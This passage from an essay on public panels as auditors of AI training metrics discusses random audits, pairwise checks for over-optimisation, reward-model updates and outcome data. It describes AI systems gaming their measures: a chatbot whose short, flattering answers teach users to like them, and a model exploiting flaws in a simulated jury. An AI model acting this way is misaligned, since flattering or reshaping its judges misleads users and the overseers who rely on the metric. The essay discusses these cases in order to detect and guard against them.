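Selection by lottery can fill every quota with people who lied about their opinions. High consensus may only mean that the organiser avoided difficult questions. Suppose a panel votes on ten proposals, passing the five uncontroversial ones and rejecting the five controversial ones. If the organiser splits each uncontroversial proposal into three, 15 out of 20 pass, and the success rate rises from 50% to 75% although nobody's opinion has changed. Participant satisfaction is no better as a test, because people may enjoy a weekend of free food and conversation even if the question they discussed was slanted.

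This need not involve bad faith. An organiser who has to show a funder that the process "worked", perhaps to win the next contract, will tend to prefer topics on which people can agree, just as a school that has to raise its test scores will tend to teach to the test.

The idea behind *Rubric Dropout* might help here. An outside auditor could list 20 possible checks, such as interviewing volunteers who dropped out, listening to a recording from one table or comparing the first draft of the briefing with the last. After the event, the auditor would pick five at random and do them. The organiser wouldn't know which five to prepare for, and doing five checks would cost much less than doing all 20.

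### Using each to check the other

A panel could audit a metric during training by periodically comparing pairs of responses, one from the current model and one from the original, without knowing which was which. If the training score kept rising while members chose the current model's responses less often, the developer would have good reason to stop training. With 400 independent comparisons each time, a fall from 60% to 50% in how often members chose the current model would be fairly easy to distinguish from chance.

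The panel could be biased and still detect over-optimisation, as long as its bias was constant. *Rubric Dropout* uses a similar comparison between two AI judges and points out that a fixed bias shifts a judge's scores by a constant amount. Such a bias can't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. But a panel that always favoured caution slightly too much couldn't detect its own capture, because the bias would affect every judgement equally.

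Developers could also use the panel's judgements to update the reward model. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, with fresh feedback before each, adds *bd* ln *k* to the true reward. If *b* is 0.1 and *d* is 5, four rounds add about 0.7. The extra feedback would correct the reward model's mistakes about what the panel wants, but if the organiser had misled the panel's members, it would not correct their judgements.

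Outcome data could help test what the organiser told the panel. Suppose a briefing predicts that a chatbot with fewer refusals will cause no more harm, and the panel therefore votes for fewer refusals. The organiser could record the prediction, measure harm for six months and reconvene the panel if the prediction was wrong. It could also break down complaints by group, which might show that a decision almost everyone supported had left blind users, for example, worse off. This wouldn't settle disagreements about values, but it would make a false briefing riskier for its author.

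Outcome data have a subtler weakness because an AI system can change the people who judge it. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that earns a high score by nudging drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach. A chatbot that gives short, flattering answers might gradually teach people to like them. Satisfaction would rise, and some of the satisfied users might sit on the next panel. An organiser could compare them with people who had never used the product, provided enough such people remained.

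Freedman's jury of software models, each standing in for one participant, would combine the two more closely. A model judged by this jury might find it hard to exploit a flaw in one juror without losing the votes of others. But the jurors are different mixtures of the same few components, so a flaw in a shared component could affect many jurors at once. Freedman presents resistance to gaming as a possible advantage, and the demonstration uses simulated people from different centuries rather than a real public.

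Nobody seems to have run a full trial in which a public panel audits a metric during training, or in which a panel reconsiders its decision in light of the outcomes. The tests that followed Anthropic's and OpenAI's consultations come close because they checked a process against its results, but neither company asked participants to revise anything in response.

Auditors would also need the freedom to publish what they find. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's legal and communications staff to approve its report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A panel that audited a company's metric would need a firmer promise that it could publish, ideally one the company signed before it knew the results.
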